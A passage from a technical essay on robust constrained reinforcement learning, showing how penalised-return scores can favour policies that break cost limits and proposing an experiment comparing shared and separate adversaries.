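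The safety claim concerns the highest cost over the whole uncertainty set, which can rank methods differently from penalised return, as the cart-and-pole results show. Robust MDPO has the highest penalised return in the table, 38.6, but an average penalty of 3.0. Non-robust MCPMD has no measurable penalty, but its penalised return of 29.7 is near the bottom. On this evidence, an engineer who must keep within the limit would prefer MCPMD.

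With too small a weight, a penalised return can even prefer a policy that breaks the limit. For the cooling machine, compare x = 8/19, which respects the heat limit for every q, with x = 8/57, which respects it only at q = 0.75. Suppose that we test both at q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with w = 3:

| Policy | Average penalised return | Lowest penalised return | Highest heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 8/19 | 1.812 | 1.727 | 1.900 |
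| x = 8/57 | 1.835 | 1.769 | 1.966 |

The unsafe policy ranks higher on both scores. A weight above about 3.7 reverses the ranking, but the safety claim doesn't determine the weight. Mankowitz and colleagues use w = 1,000, so exceeding the cost limit by 0.1 cancels 100 points of return. If the limit is 0.1, a policy could incur twice the permitted cost and offset it with 100 extra points of return.

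No weight helps if the tests leave out the cost-worst model. When tested only at q = 0.75, the unsafe policy has no violation and outscores the safe one, 1.9 to 1.727. Bossens and Nitanda caution that even their many test environments may not include the worst case. Their distortions are also mostly mild, because level x moves the parameters only x² of the way to the edge. If the 11 levels are evenly spaced, six of them lie within the first quarter of the distance.

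Averages over training runs can hide violations too, since the engineer will deploy only one of the trained policies.

### The missing comparison

More recent work uses measures closer to the safety claim. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) plots the robust cost during training on randomly generated problems and on a constrained version of RiverSwim, a chain of six islands where the cost rises downstream. It reports faster convergence than two other algorithms designed or adapted for robust constrained MDPs, but it does not compare shared with separate adversaries. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, keeps the cost budget in place when the dynamics change. It also records the base algorithm separately from the robust method built on it, which would help with the confounding in Bossens's results.

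A direct test would train the same algorithm on the same uncertainty set, once with a shared adversary and once with separate ones. A small problem with a rectangular set is best because the robust Bellman equation then gives the exact worst cases without sampling test environments. The main results would be the share of training runs that exceed the cost limit under some plausible model, the largest excess, and the guaranteed reward of the policies that comply. Both versions should use the same number of simulator calls, since separate adversaries need trajectories from two models.

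The tasks should include some where the worst model for reward differs from the worst model for cost. RiverSwim would qualify if the largest reward lies at the costly end of the chain, because a current that keeps the swimmer away from that end would lower both reward and cost. A task where one model is worst for both, like the broken machine that needs a mechanic, would serve as a control. The two formulations have the same solution on such a task, so any difference between the shared and separate arms must come from the training method.

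The test also needs more than one kind of optimiser. A Lagrangian method with separate adversaries can cycle or stop at a poor policy, so a bad result might be due to the method rather than the formulation. Adding a method that never sums the two worst cases, such as Ma's, would help show which is responsible. On a problem as small as the cooling machine, a search over all values of x gives the exact optimum of each formulation, which can be used to judge every trained policy.
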